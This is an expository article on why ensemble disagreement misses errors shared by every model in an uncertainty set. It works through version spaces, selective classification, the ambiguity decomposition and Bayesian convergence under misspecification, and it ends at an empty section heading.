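# Why ensemble disagreement cannot reveal errors shared by every model in an uncertainty set

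## Uncertainty sets, ensembles and disagreement as a warning signal

In machine learning, an *uncertainty set* is the collection of models, called *members*, that a system still treats as possible given its data. Most systems rely on one trained model, but a system that keeps several can run them all on a new input and compare their answers. Engineers commonly read a wide spread of answers as a sign that the system is uncertain. *Disagreement* is any measure of how much the members' predictions differ on one input, and *unanimity* is the case in which they are all the same. Engineers can compute disagreement without knowing the correct answer, so they can use it as a warning signal on inputs that no human has checked. However, disagreement does not reveal a *shared error*, which all members make on the same input and in the same direction. For example, if three thermometers have the same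 manufacturing fault and all read two degrees too high, comparing their readings will not expose the fault.

### Why keep more than one model

Training data seldom determine a single model from the *class*, the family of functions a learner can choose from (all straight lines, say, or every setting of the weights in a given neural network). In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices during training. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy and differed by around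 a tenth of a percentage point. Yet two randomly chosen copies gave different labels to 16.0% of the ImageNet photographs, and to 50.9% of those in ObjectNet, a test set that shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings.

Language models behave in a similar way. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much the word predictions of models with different seeds differ over the course of training. Predictions for frequent words and function words converged faster and more reliably than those for rare words and content words. This fits the idea that chance affects predictions more when there are too few training examples to determine the answer.

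Statisticians call a set of nearly equally good models a Rashomon set, after the film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it formally as all models in a class whose error on the test data is within a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$ of the error of a satisfactory reference model. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes two equally accurate models that disagree about a loan applicant, with one rejecting the applicant and the other accepting. A bank that keeps only one of these models never finds out that the decision depended on which one it kept.

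### Three ways to form the set

The cleanest method keeps every hypothesis that fits the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set it out under its traditional name, the version space. For a class $\mathcal{H}$ and training examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$,

$$\mathcal{V} = \{\, h \in \mathcal{H} : h(x_i) = y_i \ \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N \,\}.$$

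The method assumes labels without noise, so a single mistake eliminates a hypothesis. In one illustration, each hypothesis is a rectangle in the plane that labels points inside it positive and points outside it negative. When the class allows only upright rectangles, all the surviving hypotheses agree that one new point is positive and another is negative, but they disagree on a third. When the class also allows tilted rectangles, they disagree on all three. The training data are the same in both cases, so the agreement on the first two points came partly from excluding tilted rectangles.

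Real labels contain noise, and a rule that eliminates a hypothesis after one mistake would soon eliminate everything. Bayesian methods use weights. They start from a prior $p(h)$, which states how plausible each hypothesis is before any data, and multiply it by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis:

$$p(h \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(h)\, p(\mathcal{D} \mid h).$$

The result is the posterior, and a handful of random draws from it makes an uncertainty set. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for neural networks. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reviews the common substitutes. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution as closely as it can to the posterior and draws from that. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves through the space of weights, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability,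 which is slow. The Laplace approximation puts a bell curve around the single best setting of the weights. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes the least computation, repeats each prediction many times, switching off a different random selection of the network's units each time.

Deep ensembles, which come from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), are simpler still. The method trains the same network several times (the paper recommends five) on the whole dataset, each time with different random starting weights and a different random order of examples, then averages the predictions. Bagging, an older technique, instead trains each member on its own random resample of the data, which contains about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried bagging and got worse results, presumably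 because deep networks do better with more data. The members of a deep ensemble therefore share an architecture, a training objective and every training example, and differ only in their starting weights and the order of the examples. This is also the version people mostly use. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), a critical paper, calls independently trained networks "the field's deployed epistemic estimator".

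### Measuring disagreement

For numerical predictions the usual measure is the variance. If $M$ members predict $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_M$ with mean $\bar\mu$, then

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2.$$

Suppose three members forecast tomorrow's temperature as 18, 21 and 24 degrees. The mean is 21 and the variance, which measures their disagreement, is $(9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6$. In a deep ensemble, each member can also output its own variance, which estimates how much the outcome would scatter around its forecast. If those estimates are 3, 4 and 5, the variance of the combined forecast is their average plus the disagreement, $4 + 6 = 10$.

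When members output labels, one can measure disagreement by counting votes. *Active Learning for Argument Strength Estimation* (2021) uses the variation ratio, $1 - f/M$, where $f$ of the $M$ members chose the most popular label. Two votes for "rain" and one for "dry" give $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$, and a unanimous vote gives 0.

Vote counts throw away confidence: a member at 51% counts the same as a member at 99%. Mutual information keeps it. The formula needs the entropy of a prediction, $H(q) = -\sum_y q(y) \log_2 q(y)$, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin. With $q_m$ for the distribution that member $m$ predicts and $\bar q$ for the average of these distributions,

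$$I = H(\bar q) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} H(q_m),$$

the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, explain why this counts as disagreement. It is large when the set as a whole is unsure while each member on its own is confident, and that can only happen if the members are confident of different things. Here are three sets of three members, each giving a probability of rain:

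| Members' predictions | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first two sets give the same combined forecast, but their members disagree only in the first. The members of the third set all make the same confident forecast, so the mutual information is 0 whether or not it rains.

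That last point holds for every measure above, since none of the formulas contains the true outcome. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of deep ensembles for El Niño forecasting, rightly presents this as an advantage. Its measure adds up the variance of the predicted probabilities over all classes, so a forecaster can compute it before the season arrives. For the first row of the table, it is 0.21 out of a maximum of 0.5.

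### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, given the available inputs. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and better data or models could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary settles only the second. They add that the boundary between the two kinds depends on the set-up. Two groups that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once the learner has a second measurement, in which case the apparent randomness came from missing information.

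The formulas seem to match this split. The members' average entropy or noise variance is treated as aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement term is treated as epistemic. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) says that people "widely" interpret the two entropy terms this way, and *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) describes the variance version as the most common one in regression.

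Whether mutual information measures ignorance is open to dispute, even without shared errors. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, ask whether a person should count as most ignorant about a coin when every degree of bias is equally likely, or when the coin certainly has either two heads or two tails but nobody knows which. Many people would pick the first case, but mutual information is much higher in the second, at 1 bit compared with about 0.28 bits in the first.

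A more practical problem is that an ensemble's spread can change without any change in what is known. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* analyzes a case where the exact Bayesian answer is available and every member fits the same fixed dataset perfectly. The ensemble's variance differs from the exact value by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights and $\tau$ is the width of the prior. Doubling the scale of the starting weights therefore quadruples the reported uncertainty. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), which combines several programs that outline a brain structure on scans, also notes that poor image quality adds noise and can drive the programs apart, so the source of a rise in disagreement is unclear.

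The label can also mislead in the opposite direction, because disagreement can miss some of the lack of knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of an ensemble of linear models on a strongly non-linear problem, where all the members fit badly in the same way and the misfit is counted as noise in the data. *JUCAL* adds that this inconsistency disappears once the models are expressive enough. Jiménez and colleagues doubt that expressiveness is sufficient, because the constraints that make training possible on limited data can bias even a very flexible network. Disagreement therefore estimates, at best, only the part of epistemic uncertainty that makes the members' predictions differ.

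### What people use the alarm for

In active learning, where labels are expensive, the system asks people to label the inputs on which its members disagree most, as *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) did to choose galaxies for volunteers to classify. In planning, an agent that uses learned models to predict the results of its actions can penalize plans on which those models disagree. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) calls ensemble disagreement the standard epistemic signal for such models. In referral, a system answers when its members agree and passes the other cases to a person. *Wrong Together* (2026) tests a selection rule of this type on simulated users, keeping the 80% of estimated contrasts with the lowest disagreement.

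Each of these uses triggers a precaution when disagreement is high. When disagreement is low, the system proceeds without requesting a label, applying a penalty or consulting a human. Whether that is safe depends on where the true model lies relative to the set. Where outcomes are partly random, the true model is the one that gives the right probabilities. A problem is *realizable* if the true model lies in the class from which the set comes. A class or a set is *misspecified* if it does not contain the true model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that learning normally proceeds as if the class were correctly specified, because the alternative is to be uncertain over whole classes of models, which they consider impractical. They think the assumption is safe, or nearly so, for classes as flexible as deep networks.

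But an ensemble of five networks is a very small sample from that class. Even when the problem is realizable, the set can be misspecified if the training procedure hardly ever finds the true model. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues make the related point that Bayesian averaging assumes the truth is in the class and gradually settles on the single best member, whereas an ensemble combines its members and can be expected to do better when the truth lies outside the class. This gives reason to hope that an ensemble will predict better, but no assurance that its members are right on the inputs where they all agree.

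Pairs of ResNet-50s disagreed about three times as often on ObjectNet as on ImageNet, so disagreement did give some warning. But the pairs still agreed on 49.1% of the ObjectNet images, and their average accuracy was only 25.9%. Even if every correct answer fell on an image where the pair agreed, both networks gave the same wrong label to at least 23% of all images, nearly half of those on which they agreed. D'Amour and colleagues ran the same test on 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier with far more prior training. Accuracy doubled to 52.0% and disagreement halved to 25.3%, but by the same calculation both copies gave the same wrong label to at least 22.7% of images. These figures are for pairs, and all fifty ResNet-50s will agree less often than two. The BiT copies also started from one pre-trained network, so they were hardly independent. Still, a system that proceeded whenever two of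 these models agreed would have made errors very often without any warning.

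## What agreement proves when the truth is in the set, and when it is not

If the uncertainty set $\mathcal{V}$ contains the true function $f^*$, agreement among all its members at a new input $x$ proves that they are all right at $x$. Since $f^*$ is a member, every other member makes the same prediction as $f^*$ at $x$, and $f^*(x)$ is the correct answer by definition.

Suppose a grower wants to know at which temperatures a seed germinates. Seeds failed to germinate at 2 and 4 degrees and germinated at 10 and 14. The grower considers only threshold rules of the form "the seed germinates at $t$ degrees and above". The rules that fit the four trials are those with $t$ above 4 and no higher than 10. They disagree about 7 degrees, but they all predict germination at 20. If the seed follows a threshold rule, it must be one of these, so the seed will germinate at 20.

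The proof uses $f^*$ only at the input $x$, so the lemma still holds if at least one member of the set is correct at $x$. For a deep ensemble of five networks, the lemma requires at least one of the five to be correct at $x$.

### Answering only where the set agrees

Selective classification allows a classifier to decline some inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, judge such a classifier by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its risk, the error rate among those answers. Their "consistent selective strategy" keeps every hypothesis that fits the training data (the version space) and answers only where all of them agree. El-Yaniv and Wiener assume that the labels contain no noise and that the true function is in the hypothesis class. The true function therefore always stays in the version space, so by the lemma the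 risk is exactly zero. A tiny training sample lowers the coverage, but the risk is still zero.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other strategy with guaranteed zero risk can answer more inputs. For example, a strategy might answer "germinates" at 7 degrees. A threshold of 9 also fits the four trials, so if 9 were the true threshold, the grower could have seen the same results, and the strategy would have given the same answer and been wrong. To guarantee zero risk, a strategy must decline every input on which two surviving hypotheses disagree.

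How much remains to be answered depends on the class. For a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ and $m$ random training examples, the coverage is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no less than

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\left(|\mathcal{F}| \ln 2 + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With 100 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 93%. The guarantee depends on the size of the class itself, whereas the corresponding bound for a learner that answers everything and tolerates a few errors depends only on the logarithm of that size. Certainty therefore requires many more examples when the class is large, and El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for finite classes in general the guarantee cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

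For infinite classes, there may be no coverage. In one of El-Yaniv and Wiener's examples, the data lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true boundary is a straight line between them. The region where all the lines that fit the training data agree touches the arcs only at the training points, so the strategy abstains on practically every new input, however many training examples it has. El-Yaniv and Wiener do obtain a useful coverage guarantee for linear classifiers when the inputs come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions.

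To check whether infinitely many linear classifiers agree on a new input, a computer can add the input to the training data with each label in turn. If a line can separate the data in both cases, the surviving lines disagree and the strategy declines to give a label. If a line can separate the data with only one of the labels, the strategy gives that label. In the threshold example, this test rules out "fails to germinate" at 20 degrees, because no threshold fits both that label and the success at 14.

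### Skipping labels where the set agrees

The lemma can also reduce the number of labels needed. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2014) analyzes CAL, an algorithm that Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994. CAL starts with the whole class and takes unlabelled examples one at a time. If the remaining members disagree on an example, CAL requests its label and removes every member that predicted a different label. If they all agree, it skips the example.

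When the true function is in the class and the labels contain no noise, CAL loses no information by skipping labels on which all remaining members agree. The true function is one of those members, so the agreed label must be correct, and requesting it would remove no member. At every stage, CAL therefore has the same version space as a learner that has requested every label.

### When the class leaves out the truth

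Now suppose that heat also kills the seeds, and that the true rule is "germinates between 6 and 35 degrees". No threshold matches this rule everywhere, so the class is misspecified. The four trials don't reveal this, since every threshold above 4 and up to 10 still fits them. At 45 degrees, all these thresholds wrongly predict germination. CAL would skip a trial there because they agree, but that trial would have ruled out every remaining threshold and shown the grower that something was wrong with the class. CAL would instead request labels at temperatures between 4 and 10, locating the lower limit more precisely.

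Learning theorists call a setting *agnostic* when they do not assume that the class contains the truth. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2014), in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning*, point out that the version space is then usually empty, because no function in the class fits all the data. The usual remedy is to keep every function that fits nearly as well as the best one.

Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, describe a method of this kind called LESS, for "low-error selective strategy". It finds the function with the lowest training error, then keeps all functions whose training error is within a margin of that minimum. The margin depends on the amount of data, the complexity of the function class and the required confidence. LESS answers where all these functions agree and otherwise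 outputs "I don't know".

The margin is wide enough that, with high probability, the set contains the best function in the class, the one with the lowest error on the whole population. Where the set agrees, LESS therefore gives the same answer as that function. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv call this property *pointwise-competitive*. It guarantees a match with the best function, which may itself be wrong. If most seeds are exposed to temperatures between 0 and 30 degrees, the best threshold is 6, and a method that matches it will still wrongly predict germination at 45. More data can make the match more secure (Bayesian posteriors concentrate in a similar way), but it doesn't remove the best function's own errors.

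Zhang and Chaudhuri's analysis makes the size of the remaining error explicit. Their predictor $P$ may abstain, and an engineer chooses a tolerance $\eta$. For each function in the set, $P$ may contradict that function on at most a fraction $\eta$ of the inputs. Subject to this constraint, $P$ abstains as little as possible. Let $h^*$ be the best function in the class and $\nu$ its error rate. Whenever $P$ gives a wrong answer, either $h^*$ is wrong on that input too, or $P$ has contradicted $h^*$. If the set contains $h^*$, it follows that

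$$\Pr[P \text{ answers wrongly}] \le \Pr[h^* \text{ is wrong}] + \Pr[P \text{ answers and contradicts } h^*] \le \nu + \eta.$$

This is a triangle inequality, since the distance from the predictor to the truth is at most the distance from the predictor to $h^*$ plus the distance from $h^*$ to the truth. The engineer can set $\eta$ to zero by answering only where the whole set agrees, but this does not change $\nu$. The error rate among the answers can also be higher than $\nu$. Suppose that $\nu$ is 5% and that the set agrees on half the inputs. If all the errors of $h^*$ fall in that half, 10% of the answers will be wrong, even though every member agreed on them.

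With labelled examples from the same population, an engineer can estimate $\nu$ as an average, but this average does not show whether the unanimous prediction for a particular input is wrong.

### Two worlds with the same predictions

The argument from the seed example applies to any uncertainty set. Suppose two possible truths, $f$ and $g$, give the same labels on all the training inputs but different labels at a new input $x$. The training data are then the same in both cases, so with the same random seeds, training produces the same members, which make the same predictions on every input. An alarm computed only from those predictions gives the same output whether the truth is $f$ or $g$. But if the members are unanimous at $x$, their prediction must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. Therefore no such alarm can go off whenever the members share an error and stay off whenever they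 are right.

For the seeds, $f$ could be "germinates at 6 degrees and above" and $g$ "germinates between 6 and 35 degrees". Both fit all four trials. At 45 degrees, the members are right if the truth is $f$ and wrong if it is $g$. The variance, the variation ratio and the mutual information are zero in both cases. Adding more thresholds to the set or using a more elaborate formula for disagreement would not change this.

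El-Yaniv and Wiener's optimality proof also compares two possible truths that fit the same data, but both belong to the class. Both are therefore in the version space, and its members disagree at the input in question. If one truth lies outside the class, no member represents it, and the members may all agree at that input.

The argument shows that shared errors are possible, but not how common they are. Someone who knows that heat kills seeds will think $g$ far more likely than $f$, but that knowledge comes from outside the predictions. The grower could also use an alarm based on distance from the tested temperatures. It might well go off at 45 degrees, since the highest temperature tested was 14. This would be a useful precaution, but the trials and the new input are the same in both worlds, so the alarm would go off in both, including the one where the members are right.

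Essentially the same argument holds when the training labels are noisy. If $f$ and $g$ assign the same probabilities to the outcomes at the training inputs, they make any given set of training labels equally likely.

### A bound with one unknown term

For numerical predictions, the triangle inequality gives a bound at a single input. Let the members predict $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and let $y$ be the true value. The diameter $d$ of the predictions is the largest gap between any two of them, and $r$ is the distance from the truth to the nearest prediction:

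$$d = \max_{i,j} |p_i - p_j|, \qquad r = \min_j |p_j - y|.$$

Choose the member $k$ whose prediction is nearest to the truth. For any member $i$,

$$|p_i - y| \le |p_i - p_k| + |p_k - y| \le d + r.$$

No member is closer than $r$ to the truth, so every member's error lies between $r$ and $d + r$. An engineer can calculate $d$ from the predictions, but calculating $r$ requires the true value.

If three members predict 9, 10 and 11, the diameter is $d = 2$ regardless of the truth. If the truth is 10, then $r = 0$ and no error can exceed 2. If the truth is 20, then $r = 9$ and the bound is 11, which equals the error of the member that predicted 9.

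The lemma is a special case of this bound. If some member is right, $r = 0$, and if the members also agree, $d = 0$, so every error is zero. If we don't assume that some member is right, agreement only reduces the bound to $r$, and all members have the same error, of unknown size. Zhang and Chaudhuri's inequality also has one term that the engineer controls and another that depends on the truth.

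### The ambiguity decomposition

For squared error, an exact equation replaces the bound. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for an ensemble that averages its members' predictions. Let $\bar p$ be the average. The error of member $i$ is its distance from the average plus the distance from the average to the truth, so

$$(p_i - y)^2 = (p_i - \bar p)^2 + 2(p_i - \bar p)(\bar p - y) + (\bar p - y)^2.$$

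Now average both sides over the members. The middle term disappears, because the deviations from an average add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

$$\underbrace{(\bar p - y)^2}_{\text{ensemble error}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i - y)^2}_{\text{average member error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i - \bar p)^2}_{\text{spread}}.$$

The spread, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity, is the variance measure of disagreement, and it does not contain $y$. Audhkhasi, Sethy and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity*, give the same proof for weighted averages. For the predictions 9, 10 and 11, the equation gives these values:

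| True value | Average member error | Spread | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 2/3 | 2/3 | 4 |
| 20 | 100 2/3 | 2/3 | 100 |

The spread is 2/3 in every row, while the ensemble error ranges from 0 to 100. All of that change comes from the average member error, which nobody can calculate without the true value.

The minus sign in front of the spread means that, for a given average member error, disagreement reduces the ensemble's error, which is why people who build ensembles want their members to differ. Predictions of 0, 10 and 20 have a much larger spread than 9, 10 and 11, but if the truth is 10, both averages are exactly right. A large spread shows that some members are wrong, but their errors may cancel in the average.

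Averaging the members' predictions cannot cancel an error they all share. Krogh and Vedelsby observe that the members of a strongly biased ensemble implement very similar functions, so they agree even on inputs outside the training set. The spread is then small, and the ensemble's error is almost as large as the average error of its members.

Labeled examples can supply the missing term, the average member error, at least on average across inputs. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks to approximate a square wave, a function that jumps between two values. They had 200 random examples and could hold some back from each network, for instance training on 160 and holding out 40. They used the held-out examples to estimate the average member error, then subtracted the spread of the networks' predictions. Over 12 runs, the result agreed well with the ensemble's actual error. This method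 estimates the ensemble's overall error on inputs like those in the training data, but it cannot reveal a shared error at a single new input.

In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) extend the decomposition beyond squared error to a broad family of losses, including cross-entropy, which penalizes a forecast according to how little probability it gave to the actual outcome. For cross-entropy, the ensemble must combine its members with a normalized geometric mean instead of the ordinary average used for squared error. If three members all give a 90% chance of rain, their disagreement is zero, and the ensemble's loss is 0.15 bits if it rains and 3.32 bits if it stays dry.

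Disagreement is even less informative when members cast simple votes. Wood and colleagues prove that when the loss only counts wrong labels, the difference between the average member's error and the ensemble's error necessarily depends on the true label. Suppose two members vote "rain" and one votes "dry". If it rains, the majority is right and a third of the members are wrong, so voting has helped. Voting has done harm if it stays dry, because the majority is wrong while only two thirds of the members are. The votes are the same in both cases, so they cannot even show whether combining the members improved the prediction.

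A similar problem affects some losses used to train classifiers that predict a class from the sign of a score. In *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses*, Wood, Mu and Brown (2022) show that the spread term is independent of the true label only if the loss has a certain symmetry. The logistic loss has this symmetry, but the exponential loss, which the boosting method AdaBoost minimizes, does not. Its spread term in their decomposition contains the true label, so it can't serve as a warning before that label is known.

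### Why disagreement proves more than agreement

If a question has a single correct answer, two members that give different answers cannot both be right. This requires no assumption about the class, the training procedure or the location of the truth. The size of the disagreement also gives a minimum for the error:

- If the most popular label has $f$ of the $M$ votes, at most $f$ members are right. The variation ratio, $1 - f/M$, is therefore the smallest possible share of members that are wrong.
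- For numerical predictions, at least one member has an error of $d/2$ or more, because the truth cannot be closer than that to both of the predictions that are farthest apart.
- The average squared error of the members is at least the spread, since the ensemble's own error cannot be negative.

Krogh and Vedelsby used the lower bound on squared error to choose training examples. Starting from a single example of the square wave, they repeatedly drew 800 random inputs and requested the true value at the one with the largest spread. These ensembles made smaller errors than ensembles trained on random examples, and their results varied less from run to run. A large spread guaranteed an error to correct, but Krogh and Vedelsby add that "a low ambiguity does not necessarily imply a low error".

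When two classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate must be at least half the rate at which they disagree. The actual error can be far above this minimum, as it is for the image classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues.

| Models and test set | Disagreement between pairs | Minimum average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 16.0% | 8% | 24% |
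| ResNet-50 on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25% | 74% |
| BiT on ObjectNet | 25.3% | 13% | 48% |

The actual error was about three times the minimum for the ResNet-50s and nearly four times for BiT. Treating the minimum as an estimate would have greatly understated the error, especially for BiT, whose copies agreed more often.

When all members agree, each of these minimums is zero, so the errors could still be of any size. Concluding from unanimity that an error is small requires a further premise, such as that some member is right on that input, as in the lemma, or that the members' errors are independent enough to make a shared one unlikely.

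## Why more data can make every member settle on the same wrong answer

Collecting more data is the usual way to reduce epistemic uncertainty, and it does make the members of a Bayesian uncertainty set agree more. They converge on the truth if the model class contains it, and otherwise generally on the model in the class that is closest to the truth. In the second case, their disagreement shrinks towards zero, but the *approximation error*, the gap between the truth and the best model in the class, stays the same.

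### Updating when every model is wrong

Bayes' rule compares the models in the class only with each other. Suppose a coin is fair, and the class contains two models of it, one with a 0.6 probability of heads and the other with 0.8. The models start with equal weight, and 100 tosses give 50 heads. For one head and one tail, the first model's probability is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second's is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, a ratio of 1.5. Over fifty such pairs, the odds in favour of the first model grow to $1.5^{50}$, more than 600 million to one.

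Before the tosses, the two members' estimates of the chance of heads differed by 0.2. Afterwards, any practical number of draws from the posterior will almost certainly all be the 0.6 model, so the disagreement is zero and every member's estimate is 0.1 too high. Fifty heads would be fairly unusual for a 0.6 coin too, but the update still favors that model because fifty heads is even less likely under the other one.

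The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* determines which model wins. For a true distribution $p_0$ and a model $p$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p_0(y) \log_2 \frac{p_0(y)}{p(y)}.$$

This is the average extra loss, in bits, from forecasting with $p$ instead of the true probabilities. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The divergence from the fair coin is 0.03 bits for the 0.6 model and 0.32 bits for the 0.8 model, so each toss adds about 0.29 bits of evidence for the 0.6 model on average. Over 100 tosses this comes to 29 bits, which gives the odds above.

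Berk proved in 1966 that this happens much more generally. If a single model in the class has the smallest divergence from the truth, then under certain regularity conditions the posterior concentrates on that model as data accumulate (as restated by Van Oosten and Wang, 2026, in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*). Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extend this to very large classes, such as whole families of curves, provided that the prior puts enough weight near the closest model and the class is not too complex for the amount of data. They find that the posterior closes in on the best wrong model at roughly the rate one would expect if the class were correct, so the speed of convergence does not reveal the error either. Wang and Blei, in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*,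 prove that variational inference also centres on the model with the smallest divergence.

Even when two models are equally close to the truth, disagreement usually disappears, because chance variation in the data favours one of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example in which the true distribution is a bell curve with mean 0, but the class allows only means of at least 1 or at most −1. The models with means of 1 and −1 are then equally close. If the class contains only those two models, with equal prior weight and a variance of 1, 100 observations will favour one of them by more than 1,000 to one in nearly three quarters of cases.

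### A straight line through a curve

Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$ plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The training inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the class contains only straight lines with normal noise around them. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that, when the model assumes normal noise, the closest member of the class is the one with the smallest average squared distance from the true curve. This is the line that least squares would find with unlimited data.

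Its slope is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$. On this range, the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so

$$\text{slope} = \frac{1/4 - (1/2)(1/3)}{1/3 - (1/2)^2} = \frac{1/12}{1/12} = 1, \qquad \text{intercept} = \frac13 - \frac12 = -\frac16.$$

The best line is therefore $x - 1/6$. It is 1/6 too low at both ends of the training range and 1/12 too high in the middle. At $x = 3$, it predicts 2.83, but the true value is 9, an error of 6.17. This error doesn't affect which line is best because the average that defines "closest" covers only the training inputs.

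The posterior is a distribution over lines, and its spread at a given input is the disagreement there. With a weak prior and $n$ training examples, the standard deviation of the mean prediction at $x$ is approximately

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{1 + 12\left(x - \tfrac12\right)^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the points around the line. At $x = 3$, the second square root is $\sqrt{76}$, or about 8.7. The value of $s$ is about 0.125, as calculated below.

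| Training examples | Posterior standard deviation at $x = 3$ | Error of the best line | Error divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 6.17 | 57 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 6.17 | 567 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0011 | 6.17 | 5,670 |

Disagreement rises outside the training range. At $x = 3$ it is nearly nine times as high as at $x = 0.5$, which correctly indicates that the prediction there is less reliable, though the error is 74 times as large. The absolute level of disagreement is more of a problem, because an alarm set to go off when the standard deviation exceeds 0.05 will go off at $x = 3$ after 100 examples but not after 10,000, although the prediction is just as wrong.

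Ensemble disagreement doesn't reveal this error either. If five members fit a line to the same data by least squares, they all find the same line whatever their starting weights, so their disagreement is zero even when $n$ is small. With bagging, the lines differ by about as much as the draws from the posterior, and this difference also shrinks as $n$ grows.

### The misfit counts as noise

The value of $s$ includes more than the real noise. Around the best line, the true curve itself has a variance of

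$$\mathrm{Var}(x^2) - \mathrm{Var}(x) = \frac{4}{45} - \frac{1}{12} = \frac{1}{180} \approx 0.0056.$$

The real noise has a variance of 0.01. A model made of a line and a noise term can only fit the misfit as noise, so its estimate of the noise variance approaches 0.0156, which gives $s = 0.125$ instead of 0.1. More than a third of the variance labeled aleatoric is therefore misfit. A reader who takes the label literally will conclude that this part can't be reduced, but adding a squared term would remove it completely.

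Deep ensembles can show the same pattern. According to *JUCAL*, an ensemble whose members are regularized too strongly (penalized too much for complexity) usually overestimates aleatoric uncertainty and underestimates epistemic uncertainty.

In this example, someone with the true outcomes could find the misfit by plotting the residuals, which tend to be positive at both ends of the range and negative in the middle. They could also find it by training a second model to predict the first model's errors.

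Some wrong assumptions do little harm. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that if the class contains the true curve and only the shape of the noise is wrong, a model that assumes normal noise still converges to the right curve, provided that the real noise averages zero and very large deviations are rare enough. But acting on the right average can still be a mistake. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, describe a car approaching a split in its lane. The correct distribution has two peaks, but a model that assumes a single bell curve predicts the average of the two lanes and steers the car between them. More examples of drivers taking each lane would only bring the ensemble members' predictions closer to that average.

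### Approximation uncertainty and model uncertainty

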